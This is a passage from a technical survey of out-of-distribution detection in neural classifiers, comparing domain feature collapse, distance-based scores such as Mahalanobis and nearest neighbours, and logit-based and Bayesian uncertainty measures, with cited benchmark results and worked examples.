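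Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, is the obvious candidate for removing the constant feature. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in a linear model. Each input is x = y·a + s, where the label y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is other variation, independent of the label. The features are z = Ax, and training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. Weights in A raise the penalty without improving the predictions if they respond to a direction other than a. At the optimum these weights are zero, so a shift in any such direction leaves the features unchanged, even if the training inputs never varied in that direction.

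Without the penalty, gradient descent would leave the weights for an unused direction at their starting values. Real networks are also nonlinear, rarely reach an exact optimum, and often start from pretrained weights that already respond to many differences between inputs. So the theory gives a reason to expect features to lose some information, but not all of it.

*Domain Feature Collapse* covers partial loss of information by using Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate when information is scarce. Suppose ID and OOD inputs are equally common, so that one bit is enough to distinguish them. If the features contain 0.1 bits of this information, any detector must be wrong at least 32% of the time. If they contain half a bit, the minimum is 11%. The inequality also implies that if a detector has a low error rate, its features must contain at least a certain amount of information.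 As with total variation, a high error rate doesn't prove that the features lack information, because a detector may fail to use information that is there, as the paper acknowledges.

### What Domain Bench found

Yang, Kar and colleagues tested their theory on Domain Bench, a collection of 11 single-domain datasets that includes butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, food and yoga poses. For each dataset, they chose a third of the classes at random, left them out of training and used them as in-domain OOD data. They repeated this with five random choices. The out-of-domain data were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenery, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

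They compared a frozen DINOv2 network, used exactly as pretrained, with networks fine-tuned from pretrained weights on the known classes. The table gives the average FPR@95, excluding a dataset of rocks that they treat as an outlier. A detector with no information would score about 95%.

| Features | Score | In-domain FPR@95 | Out-of-domain FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
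| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Largest softmax probability | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Largest softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same network design and score. Fine-tuning made DINOv2 better at detecting new classes from the same domain and much worse at detecting images from other domains, as the theory predicts. The decline is striking because no person would confuse colon tissue with a handwritten digit.

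However, the collapse is not complete, because most of the difference between domains survives training. With an FPR@95 of 16.2%, the total variation between the ResNet-50's ID and out-of-domain features must average at least 0.79. By Fano's inequality, those features contain at least half of the one bit that a perfect detector would need.

Some of the worst failures come from the score rather than the features. On the colon data, the fine-tuned ResNet-50's largest softmax probability had an FPR@95 of 96.1% against textures, which is no better than guessing. The Mahalanobis score, computed from the same network's features, had an FPR@95 of 13.2%, so the features did contain the information needed to detect textures.

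Yang, Kar and colleagues also built a two-stage detector. It first rejects any image too far from the training data in the frozen DINOv2 features, using a threshold that accepts 99% of training images, and then applies an ordinary detector to the fine-tuned features. With nearest neighbours on the ResNet-50, this cut the out-of-domain FPR@95 from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the in-domain FPR@95 almost unchanged, at 64.3%. They take this as strong evidence for their theory. The result shows that the frozen features make other domains easier to detect, but a better use of the fine-tuned features might also have closed part of the gap.

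### How far real networks compress

*Domain Feature Collapse* does not measure how much domain information the features contain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* comes closer by measuring how many directions the features of ID images actually use. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but they may vary together. Let p_i be the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th of the features' principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another. The effective rank is

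exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

If the variance is spread equally over five directions and the rest have none, the effective rank is 5.

If all the images in a class had the same features, the features of C classes would vary along at most C − 1 directions. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank of the features was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, so these networks had compressed their features almost as far as classification allows. The networks trained on the other two datasets, waste and rocks, did not compress theirs as far. For rocks, 90% of the feature variance was within classes.

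If compression caused detection to fail, the most compressed networks should be the worst at detecting other domains. The next table combines the effective ranks with the Domain Bench results for six of the datasets. Both papers use a ResNet-50 fine-tuned in much the same way.

| Dataset | Known classes | Training images | Effective rank | Out-of-domain FPR@95 (Mahalanobis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
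| Kidney tissue | 5 | 108,060 | 5.3 | 3.8% |
| Colon tissue | 6 | 46,650 | 5.2 | 12.5% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 14,625 | 8.1 | 13.7% |
| Food | 67 | 50,250 | 65.3 | 52.1% |
| Waste | 6 | 2,310 | 79.0 | 13.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 1,245 | 307.9 | 44.2% |

The results don't follow that pattern. The kidney-tissue network is highly compressed but has the lowest error, so a low effective rank is not enough to make detection fail. The rock network is by far the least compressed and has the second-highest error. The datasets differ in many other ways, including the number of training images, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of compression.

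One reason is that the effective rank describes only ID features. A network may produce almost no variation in 2,000 directions for colon tissue and still respond in those directions to a photograph of a street. *Beyond the Class Subspace* finds signs of this. OOD features extended further outside the directions that separate the classes than ID features did in 28 of 30 training runs on the six compressed datasets, and in all ten runs on the other two.

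The paper proves that distance-based and logit-based scores lose sensitivity if ID and OOD features look alike within the class directions and both have little energy outside them. The measurements suggest that the second condition holds only approximately for OOD inputs, so training seems to have weakened the OOD signal without erasing it. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore "do not claim that no scoring rule could recover the signal."

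They have better evidence that the training objective is responsible. When they fine-tuned DINOv2 on a single domain, its effective rank fell during training and its FPR@95 tended to rise. They also trained ResNet-50s on an additional task, predicting the part of a frozen DINOv2 network's features that does not separate the known classes. This task used no OOD images. Averaged over the eight datasets, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR@95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9% out of domain and from 70.1% to 59.1% in domain. These results fit the first premise of Li and colleagues' argument, which implies that changing the training objective changes what can be detected from the features.

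### Features learned without labels

Even if labels cause a network to discard useful information, training without them doesn't always preserve the information a detector needs. The frozen DINOv2 network, which learned without labels, was almost perfect at detecting other domains but worse than the fine-tuned networks at detecting new classes within a domain. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) explains this weakness with a counterpart to the theorem on domain feature collapse.

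A network trained without labels still learns a task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated or recognising that two altered copies show the same original. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the task depends only on x₁. By the same reasoning as before, a minimal sufficient representation for the task contains no information about x₂. If the classes depend only on x₂, the features can't show whether an image belongs to a known class or a new one. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness. They also prove that choosing different known classes won't help, since selecting images by x₂ doesn't change the distribution of x₁.

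For example, a network can match two altered copies of a photograph of a face by identifying the person, so it may not need to encode the expression. When Yang, Yu and Desell mapped which parts of a face most affected such a network, the eyebrows and mouth, which matter most for expressions, did not stand out.

They tested the idea by holding out a quarter of the classes in three datasets as OOD data, with three random choices of classes. The table gives the AUROC of a classifier trained with labels and of three methods trained without them. SimCLR is the method that matches altered copies. The diffusion method hides parts of an image, fills them in with a generative model and measures how different the result looks from the original.

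| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, largest softmax probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbours | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |

The methods without labels did little better than guessing on faces and cars. Labels clearly helped, but the classifier's FPR@95 was still between 81% and 89% on the three datasets.

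Yang, Yu and Desell tested CLIPN, a detector built on a network pretrained on captioned images, without further training. Its best AUROC was 0.811 on cars and 0.849 on food, both higher than the classifier's, but only 0.587 on faces. The captions in its training data often included a car's make and model, but they used emotion words more loosely, such as describing a fist as angry in a picture with no face.

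As in the earlier experiments, a poor score doesn't prove that the features contain no information about the new classes. On colon tissue, *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports an in-domain FPR@95 of 100% for the Mahalanobis score on frozen DINOv2 features, and concludes that the features retain no information about the type of tissue. But in Domain Bench, the nearest-neighbour score on features from the same frozen network had an FPR@95 of 67.4%. The total variation was therefore at least 0.27, so the features did contain some information about the new classes.

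Features learned without labels can sometimes reveal new classes. SimCLR did reasonably well when Yang, Yu and Desell held out classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike, and it did well on far OOD data. Their theorem guarantees failure only if the training task is independent of the classes. SimCLR trains a network to match two altered copies of a photograph, and the features it learns this way probably help distinguish a ship from a frog.

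## When the information is in the features but cannot be picked out

Even if the cat-and-dog classifier happens to have a feature that responds to metal, a detector needs a way to pick out that feature. The photographs of cats and dogs don't show which of the 512 features would distinguish an aeroplane from a cat or dog.

Li and colleagues' second argument against feature-based detectors is that, even when ID and OOD inputs have different features, the best way to measure distance depends on where the OOD inputs lie. The designer has only ID data, and so has to weight the directions in feature space without knowing which will separate OOD inputs from ID ones.

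### How distance-based detectors work

The Mahalanobis score comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). To set it up, the designer first averages the training features of each known class, which gives a mean vector μ_k for class k. The designer then subtracts from each training image's features the mean of its own class, and uses these differences to estimate a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. All classes share one matrix. The squared distance from a new feature vector z to class k is

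M_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

and the score is minus the smallest of these distances.

The formula is easier to read along the principal directions of Σ, which are uncorrelated with one another. If λ_i is the ID variance along direction i, and l_i is how far z lies from the class mean in that direction, then

M_k(z) = Σ_i l_i² / λ_i.

Each deviation is therefore measured in standard deviations. If one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1, a deviation of 10 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 5 in the second adds 25. Rescaling the directions so that they all have the same variance is called whitening.

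The 2018 version combined distances from several layers of the network. It set each layer's weight using OOD images, separately for each OOD dataset, as Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. Later versions usually use only the next-to-last layer and need no OOD data.

The Mahalanobis score works best when the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features of real classes failed a statistical test of this assumption. Their detector doesn't rely on the assumption. It scales every feature vector to length 1, measures the distance to the k-th closest training example (k = 50 for CIFAR-10), and uses the negative of that distance as the score.

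On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR@95 of 29.2% over five OOD datasets, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. But the Mahalanobis score did better on house numbers, where it accepted 9.2% of the OOD images and the nearest-neighbour score accepted 28.0%. On photographs of scenes, the Mahalanobis score accepted 83.5% and the nearest-neighbour score 47.8%. Both scores used the same features from the same network and differed only in how they measured distance.

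### One informative feature among 512

OOD inputs can be much harder to detect when we don't know the direction in which their features differ from ID features. For example, suppose the ID features are 512 independent numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The OOD features are the same, except that one of them has a mean of 3.

A designer who knows which feature has shifted can use that feature alone as the OOD score. This gives the best possible detector, because the likelihood ratio depends only on that feature. Its AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

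A designer without this knowledge can use the Mahalanobis distance. Here Σ is the identity matrix, so the squared distance is the sum of the squares of all 512 features. This sum averages 512 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 32, and 521 for OOD inputs, with a standard deviation of about 32.6. The sum for a random OOD input exceeds the sum for a random ID input by 9 on average, with a standard deviation of about 46, so the AUROC is roughly Φ(9/46), or 0.58. The squared distance has an FPR@95 of 91%, compared with 9% for the informed detector.

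The 511 other features each add a little noise to the squared distance, and together they obscure the shift in the one informative feature. The shift would have to exceed 10 standard deviations for the squared distance to reach an AUROC of 0.98. Not knowing the sign of the shift lowers the AUROC much less, since the square of the informative feature alone still has an AUROC of 0.97.

Balachandran proves a general version of this result. Suppose ID and OOD features are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by a vector Δ. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fitted to a single ID distribution then depends only on the length of Σ^(−1/2)Δ, the shift after whitening. The direction of the whitened shift doesn't matter, because whitened ID features spread equally in every direction and a rotation leaves all distances from the centre unchanged. In the example, a shift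 of 0.13 in every feature has the same length as a shift of 3 in one feature, so both give an AUROC of 0.58.

Balachandran extends the claim to other scores that follow the shape of the ID distribution, but the claim doesn't cover every score a designer could build from ID data. For example, a detector that used the largest absolute value among the 512 features would have an AUROC of about 0.67 if the whole shift were in one feature, but about 0.52 if the shift were spread evenly. The designer can therefore do better than the squared distance without OOD examples, but only by assuming something about the shift that the ID data can't confirm.

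### The gap between an oracle and a detector

Balachandran also compared real detectors with an oracle probe in 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents. The gap between them is the probe's AUROC minus the AUROC of the best detector fitted to ID data alone.

The gap between the oracle and the best detector was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and between 0.02 and 0.10 in most near-OOD settings. The largest gap, 0.287, was for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, a class held out from training, where the oracle reached 0.882 and the best detector 0.595. Balachandran calls such inputs decodable but not detectable.

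These comparisons are not quite equivalent, because the oracle used 77 numbers that describe how the network responds when parts of it are switched off, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors used the ordinary features. In one setting the Mahalanobis detector beat the oracle, by 0.940 to 0.918, so the oracle's score is not an upper limit. Another of Balachandran's tests gave the oracle and the distance-based detectors the same features. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the oracle's AUROC was 0.953, while the better of the two distance-based detectors had 0.635. With a vision transformer on the same data, the oracle had 0.977 and the better distance-based detector had 0.919. The gap can therefore be large even when the features are identical, and its size depends heavily on the network.

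An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gap grows as OOD data get closer to the training data, based on a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and the distance. Balachandran has retracted this claim because the measure of distance was the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector, and a low AUROC tends to produce a large gap whatever the data. With an independent measure of distance, the correlation over nine pairs of datasets was −0.035.

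### Choosing directions with the help of OOD data

Li and colleagues tested how much the irrelevant directions worsen detection on ImageNet-1K, using the four networks from their oracle-probe experiment. They computed the principal directions of the ID and OOD features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis detector the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle probe.

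This test used OOD data both to find the directions and to decide how many to keep. Some of the gain might have come from dropping noisy directions, which a designer could do without OOD data. But Li and colleagues also tested the chosen directions on other OOD datasets. With the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it clearly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Some directions that are noise for one OOD dataset must therefore help detect another.

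Lee and Kang measured this failure to transfer on a larger scale, with 11 networks for ImageNet-1K and six for CIFAR-100. They fitted a linear detector to whitened features, either on half of the OOD dataset that they would test it on or on the other OOD datasets in the benchmark. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with that of a distance-based score that uses no OOD data.

| ID data | No OOD data | Fitted on the same OOD dataset | Fitted on other OOD datasets |
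|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

Most of the apparent gain disappeared when the OOD dataset was new. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the score that used no OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, it kept a small advantage, so the useful directions are not completely different for every dataset.

Lee and Kang explain the loss with a short formula. Let Δ be the shift of the new OOD dataset after whitening, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the datasets used for fitting. A linear detector fitted to the new dataset separates its mean from the ID mean by ‖Δ‖ standard deviations. One fitted to the other datasets achieves only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is

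‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

With the earlier shift of 3, an angle of 60 degrees reduces the separation from 3 to 1.5 and the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86. A right angle reduces the AUROC to 0.5. Across the ImageNet networks, the average cosine for the full features was 0.49, or an angle of about 61 degrees. The formula assumes that ID and OOD features have the same covariance, which is rarely exactly true, but its predictions correlated at 0.975 with the measured losses.

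### Why ID variance is a poor guide

Without OOD data, a designer can still ask whether the useful directions tend to be those where ID features vary a lot or a little. The Mahalanobis score divides by the standard deviation in each direction, then weights all directions equally. Ordinary distance, which the nearest-neighbour score uses, is influenced most by high-variance directions.

If one feature in the 512-feature example instead had a standard deviation of 10, it would dominate the ordinary distance from the centre. That distance would have an AUROC of over 0.96 for OOD inputs that differ by three standard deviations in that feature. For OOD inputs that differ by three standard deviations in one of the other features, the AUROC would be about 0.53, because the dominant feature would hide the difference. The Mahalanobis score would have an AUROC of 0.58 in both cases.

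Balachandran argues that whitening is often the wrong choice. In four settings, 86% to 94% of the squared shift between ID and OOD inputs lay in the tenth of directions with the highest variance. The Mahalanobis score drew 9% to 27% of its separation from the tenth with the lowest variance, which held at most 0.5% of the squared shift. Balachandran regards this as effort spent on noise. But the 9% to 27% is a share of the separation, and whitening gives every direction the same amount of ID noise. An average tenth of the directions would contribute 10% of the separation, so the lowest-variance tenth mostly contributed at least the average amount.

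Better evidence comes from gradually replacing Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. In Balachandran's tests, this raised the AUROC in four of six settings, by up to 0.08, and lowered it in the other two, by up to 0.03. Li and colleagues made the same change to a Mahalanobis detector for ResNet-50 features on ImageNet-1K, and detection improved steadily until the replacement was complete.

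Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) also found the signal in high-variance directions in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, OOD inputs were clearly further away than ID inputs along the top 120 directions and about equally far away along the rest. As in the 512-feature example, the many uninformative directions made up much of the total distance, and the AUROC was 0.75.

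Other studies found the opposite. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a classifier restricted to the nine highest-variance directions was right 94.1% of the time, while one restricted to the other 503 was right only 20.5%. Yet house numbers, used as OOD data, differed from ID data even in directions that were nearly useless for classification. In *MaRS* (2026), OOD inputs deviated 1.64 times more, relative to the ID variance, in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones.

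Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of OOD data. New classes that resemble the known ones plausibly differ along the directions that separate classes, which have high variance in a trained classifier, while house numbers differ from photographs of objects in many other ways. The most useful directions also depend on the network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) recomputed the Mahalanobis score with only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. Some networks came close to their best result with just a few high-variance directions, others needed most of the directions, and one vision transformer did best mainly with low-variance ones. ID variance alone therefore doesn't show which directions to keep.

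In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues describe the unfavourable case for ordinary distance as a mismatch between variance and discriminability, in which the directions that separate ID from OOD inputs are those with little ID variance. Their theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance between the nearest-neighbour scores of ID and OOD inputs by ε + 4τ². Here ε measures how much the two groups differ in the high-variance directions, and τ² limits the average squared length of the features outside those directions. (The steps of the proof support a term proportional to τ, which is larger than τ² when τ is small.)

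However, a small bound doesn't imply a poor AUROC. If every ID input had a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.001 and every OOD input had one of 0.002, the scores would still separate the groups perfectly. The theorem shows why the difference between ID and OOD scores may be small in absolute terms, but detection fails only if the ID scores vary enough to hide that difference.

Whitening should help here because it enlarges deviations in low-variance directions. Yang and colleagues reply that practical detectors limit this enlargement by adding a constant to the variances so that Σ can be inverted safely. Their argument again depends on OOD features having little energy outside the main directions, which is only roughly true.

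### Repairs that use only ID data

Several methods change the distance without using OOD examples. Each of them replaces knowledge of the OOD data with an assumption.

The simplest repair changes the length of the feature vectors. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), these lengths vary in ways that the fitted Gaussians don't predict, and this harms detection. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the variation. Janiak and colleagues generalise this by dividing each vector z by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives them all length 1. They choose β for each network based on how many directions the ID features vary in locally and how quickly the within-class variance falls from one principal direction to the next.

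Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed, aims directly at the uninformative directions. It fits one more bell-shaped distribution to all the training features together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the squared distance to its centre:

R_k(z) = M_k(z) − M_0(z).

In a direction where all the known classes have the same mean, the variance within classes equals the variance of the whole training set. Both distances then contain the same term for that direction, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Ren and colleagues simulated data in which the known classes differed from each other and from the OOD inputs in only one dimension. The ordinary Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.83, and the relative score had an AUROC of 1.00.

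The same subtraction can remove the signal. Neither cats nor dogs are metallic, so a feature that responds to metal has the same mean for both classes and does not affect the relative Mahalanobis distance, even when an aeroplane gives it an extreme value. If the 512-feature example has a single known class, M_1 and M_0 are identical, so every input gets a score of zero and the AUROC is 0.5. The method therefore assumes that OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in the same ways that known classes differ from one another.

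This assumption is more reasonable for near OOD data, but Ren and colleagues' results on such data depended on how the network was trained. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the relative distance raised the AUROC of a pretrained vision transformer from 0.672 to 0.799. After they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, the relative distance lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.944 to 0.931. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions.

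ViM, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), makes nearly the opposite assumption. It finds the directions along which the training features mostly lie and measures the length of the part of z outside them, called the residual. It then combines this length with the logits l_j. A higher value of

α ‖residual‖ − log Σ_j e^(l_j)

means that the input seems more OOD. The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale, and comes from the training data. Wang and colleagues reason that the logits miss differences that don't affect classification, while the residual misses how strongly an input resembles a known class. On one ImageNet-1K network, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.909 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best of the earlier methods they tested.

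Janiak and colleagues compared these methods on 12 transformer networks for ImageNet-1K and five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR@95.

| Detector | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1% |
| ViM | 38.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length 1 | 36.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, β chosen from ID data | 35.8% |
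| Mahalanobis, β chosen from ID data | 35.3% |

The best repair lowered the error of the Mahalanobis detector by only 1.9 percentage points. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM gave no improvement on average, although each helped on some networks. The best value of β varied widely between OOD datasets, so no single value chosen from ID data can be the best for all of them. Li and colleagues found similarly on ImageNet-OOD that, for vision transformers, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM hardly changed the AUROC or lowered it, while directions chosen with OOD data gave the best result for every network.

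Lee and Kang had more success with a score that divides the squared distance to the nearest class by the variance of the squared distances to all the classes. An ID input usually lies close to its own class and much further from most others, so its distances vary a great deal. This score uses only ID data, and it beat the Mahalanobis score with length-1 features on 16 of 17 networks. Fitting a linear combination of the same two quantities to other OOD datasets added only 0.22 percentage points of AUROC on ImageNet-1K. OOD data therefore helped little with these two quantities, but they summarise the whole feature vector and can't isolate one informative direction.

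### Changing the features instead of the distance

Teacher-guided training, the extra training task that improved detection on single-domain datasets, makes the useful differences larger in the features themselves. Yang and colleagues take the features of the teacher, the frozen DINOv2 network, and remove the part that lies along the differences between the class means. A small additional network takes the features of the classifier being trained and learns to predict the direction of the remaining part of the teacher's features. The loss is the usual classification loss plus 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the prediction and its target. After training, they discard the teacher and the additional network, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

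The classifier must now keep variation that doesn't help to tell its classes apart. For yoga poses, the effective rank of the features rose from 4.5 to 47. With OOD as the positive class, the nearest-neighbour score's FPR@95 on images from other domains fell from 35.0% to 22.7%, averaged over eight datasets. Even a detector that weights directions without knowing which ones carry a signal improves when more of them do.

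The help comes from both the ID data and the broad collection of images that DINOv2 learned from, which determines which differences the classifier learns to keep. When Yang and colleagues used the method to fine-tune a DINOv2 network, which started with the same knowledge as its teacher, the Mahalanobis score's error on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The frozen teacher's features were almost perfect there, so much of the useful information still didn't reach the trained classifiers in a form that the Mahalanobis distance could use.

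## Why uncertainty about the label is not evidence of novelty

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs gives the two labels similar probabilities when a photograph shows both animals, even if the photograph comes from the same source as the training data. A photograph of an aeroplane comes from a different source, yet the classifier may give "cat" a probability close to 1. Li and colleagues argue that logit-based detectors wrongly flag the first image as out-of-distribution and accept the second, because logits reflect only label uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to.

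### Four scores from the same logits

Let l_1, …, l_K be the logits for K known classes. The softmax probability of class k is

p_k = e^(l_k) / Σ_j e^(l_j).

Most logit-based detectors use one of four scores:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_k p_k |
| Maximum logit | max_k l_k |
| Negative entropy | Σ_k p_k log p_k |
| Energy score | log Σ_j e^(l_j) |

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share, so negative entropy is higher for confident predictions. The maximum softmax probability and the entropy depend only on the differences between the logits, while the maximum logit and the energy score also depend on how large the logits are. The two earlier examples, with logits of 4 and 1 and logits of 1 and −2, have the same softmax probabilities but energy scores of 4.05 and 1.05.

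The next table applies the four scores to three images, with made-up logits.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog) | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Negative entropy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0, 4 | 0.98 | 4.0 | −0.09 | 4.02 |
| A cat and a dog together | 2, 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | −0.69 | 2.69 |
| An aeroplane | 4.6, 0 | 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.06 | 4.61 |

All four scores rank the aeroplane as the most in-distribution of the three images and the ambiguous photograph as the least. Any threshold that flags the aeroplane therefore also flags the other two.

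The classifier is highly confident about the aeroplane because of how its last layer works. The difference between the two logits is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant. If the constant is zero, doubling every feature doubles the difference. A difference of 2.3 gives a probability of 0.91, a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99 and a difference of 9.2 gives 0.9999. Confidence therefore keeps rising as an input moves away from the boundary between the classes, even after the input has left the region where the training data lie. A distance-based detector could flag such an input.

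Better training would not remove the problem. By Bayes' rule, the correct label probabilities are

p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y) / p(x).

Suppose one image is a thousand times rarer than another, both among cats and among dogs. Then p(x | y) and p(x) are both a thousand times smaller for the rarer image, so the label probabilities are the same for both images. But if Q produces both images equally often, the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), which the best possible detector uses, is a thousand times larger for the rarer one. Even perfect label probabilities would not reveal this difference.

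The maximum logit and the energy score depend on the size of the logits, so they could in principle reflect how rare an image is. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes the energy score but not the loss, so the loss does not tie the energy score to p(x). These scores rely instead on the fact that OOD inputs tend to activate a network less strongly, which makes their logits smaller (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023, *ImageNet-OOD*).

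### Ambiguous photographs and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues tested for both kinds of error. For the first, they used ImageNet-1K images that human annotators had given more than one correct label, such as scenes with several objects. These images are ID, but five networks were much less certain about them than about other ID images. Logit-based scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

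Ambiguity makes detection harder, but it may not cause most of the errors. The AUROC for all ID images is the average of the AUROCs for ambiguous and unambiguous ones, weighted by each group's share of the images. Suppose a fifth of ID images are ambiguous, with an AUROC of 0.6, and the overall AUROC is 0.80. The AUROC for the unambiguous images is then 0.85, so removing every ambiguous image would raise the overall AUROC by only 0.05.

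Li and colleagues also examined the second kind of error, in which OOD images receive confident labels. On the "Striped" class of the Textures dataset, the logit-based scores did about as well as random guessing. In a smaller experiment, they trained LeNet-5, an early image network, on cars and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The network confidently classified many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

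"Striped" is an unusually bad case, but the average results are also poor. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD data. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for each of the other three scores. Results varied widely between networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit accepted 84.6% of OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 network.

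Li and colleagues attribute these errors to low uncertainty on OOD images. But an OOD image passes if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images. If the classifier is very unsure about that 5%, moderate confidence is enough for an OOD image to pass. Ambiguous ID images thus let more OOD images through by lowering the threshold.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data, Multi-NLI, cover many genres, including fiction and transcribed conversation. BART classified 96.3% of ID test examples correctly. The OOD data were SNLI, which consists of image captions, and QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. In the results table, FPR@95 is 95% to 96% on SNLI and 83% to 88% on QNLI, although the QNLI figure in the main text is above 92%.

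On SNLI, the scores were no better than guessing at telling its inputs from Multi-NLI's. Whether this is a failure depends on what the detector is for. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so moving to captions is a covariate shift, and high confidence on captions is justified if the model classifies them well.

### Bayesian and ensemble uncertainty

A common reply is that detectors should use only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty with a posterior, a probability distribution over its weights θ that favours weights that fit the training data. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers approximate it. For example, they use an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points, or Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a single network's prediction with random parts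 of the network switched off each time.

Averaging the predictions over the posterior gives the network's overall label probabilities. Their entropy, the total uncertainty, splits into two parts:

H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ).

The first part, aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty of each set of weights' prediction, averaged over the sets. It comes from the ambiguity of the inputs, so more data won't remove it. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures how much the predictions differ between sets of weights, and more data should reduce it.

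Suppose an ensemble has two networks. For the photograph of a cat and a dog, both networks give each label a probability of 0.5, so the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. For the aeroplane, one network gives cat a probability of 0.99 and the other gives dog 0.99. The average is again 0.5 for each label, so the total is still one bit, but 0.92 bits of it are epistemic. A detector that uses only the epistemic part will flag the aeroplane and accept the ambiguous photograph. But if both networks call the aeroplane a cat with probability 0.99, the epistemic part is zero and the detector misses it.

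Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about labels. They argue that as the ID data grow without limit, the posterior narrows to a single set of weights and no disagreement remains, yet aeroplanes are still OOD. Even perfect knowledge of epistemic uncertainty would therefore not solve OOD detection.

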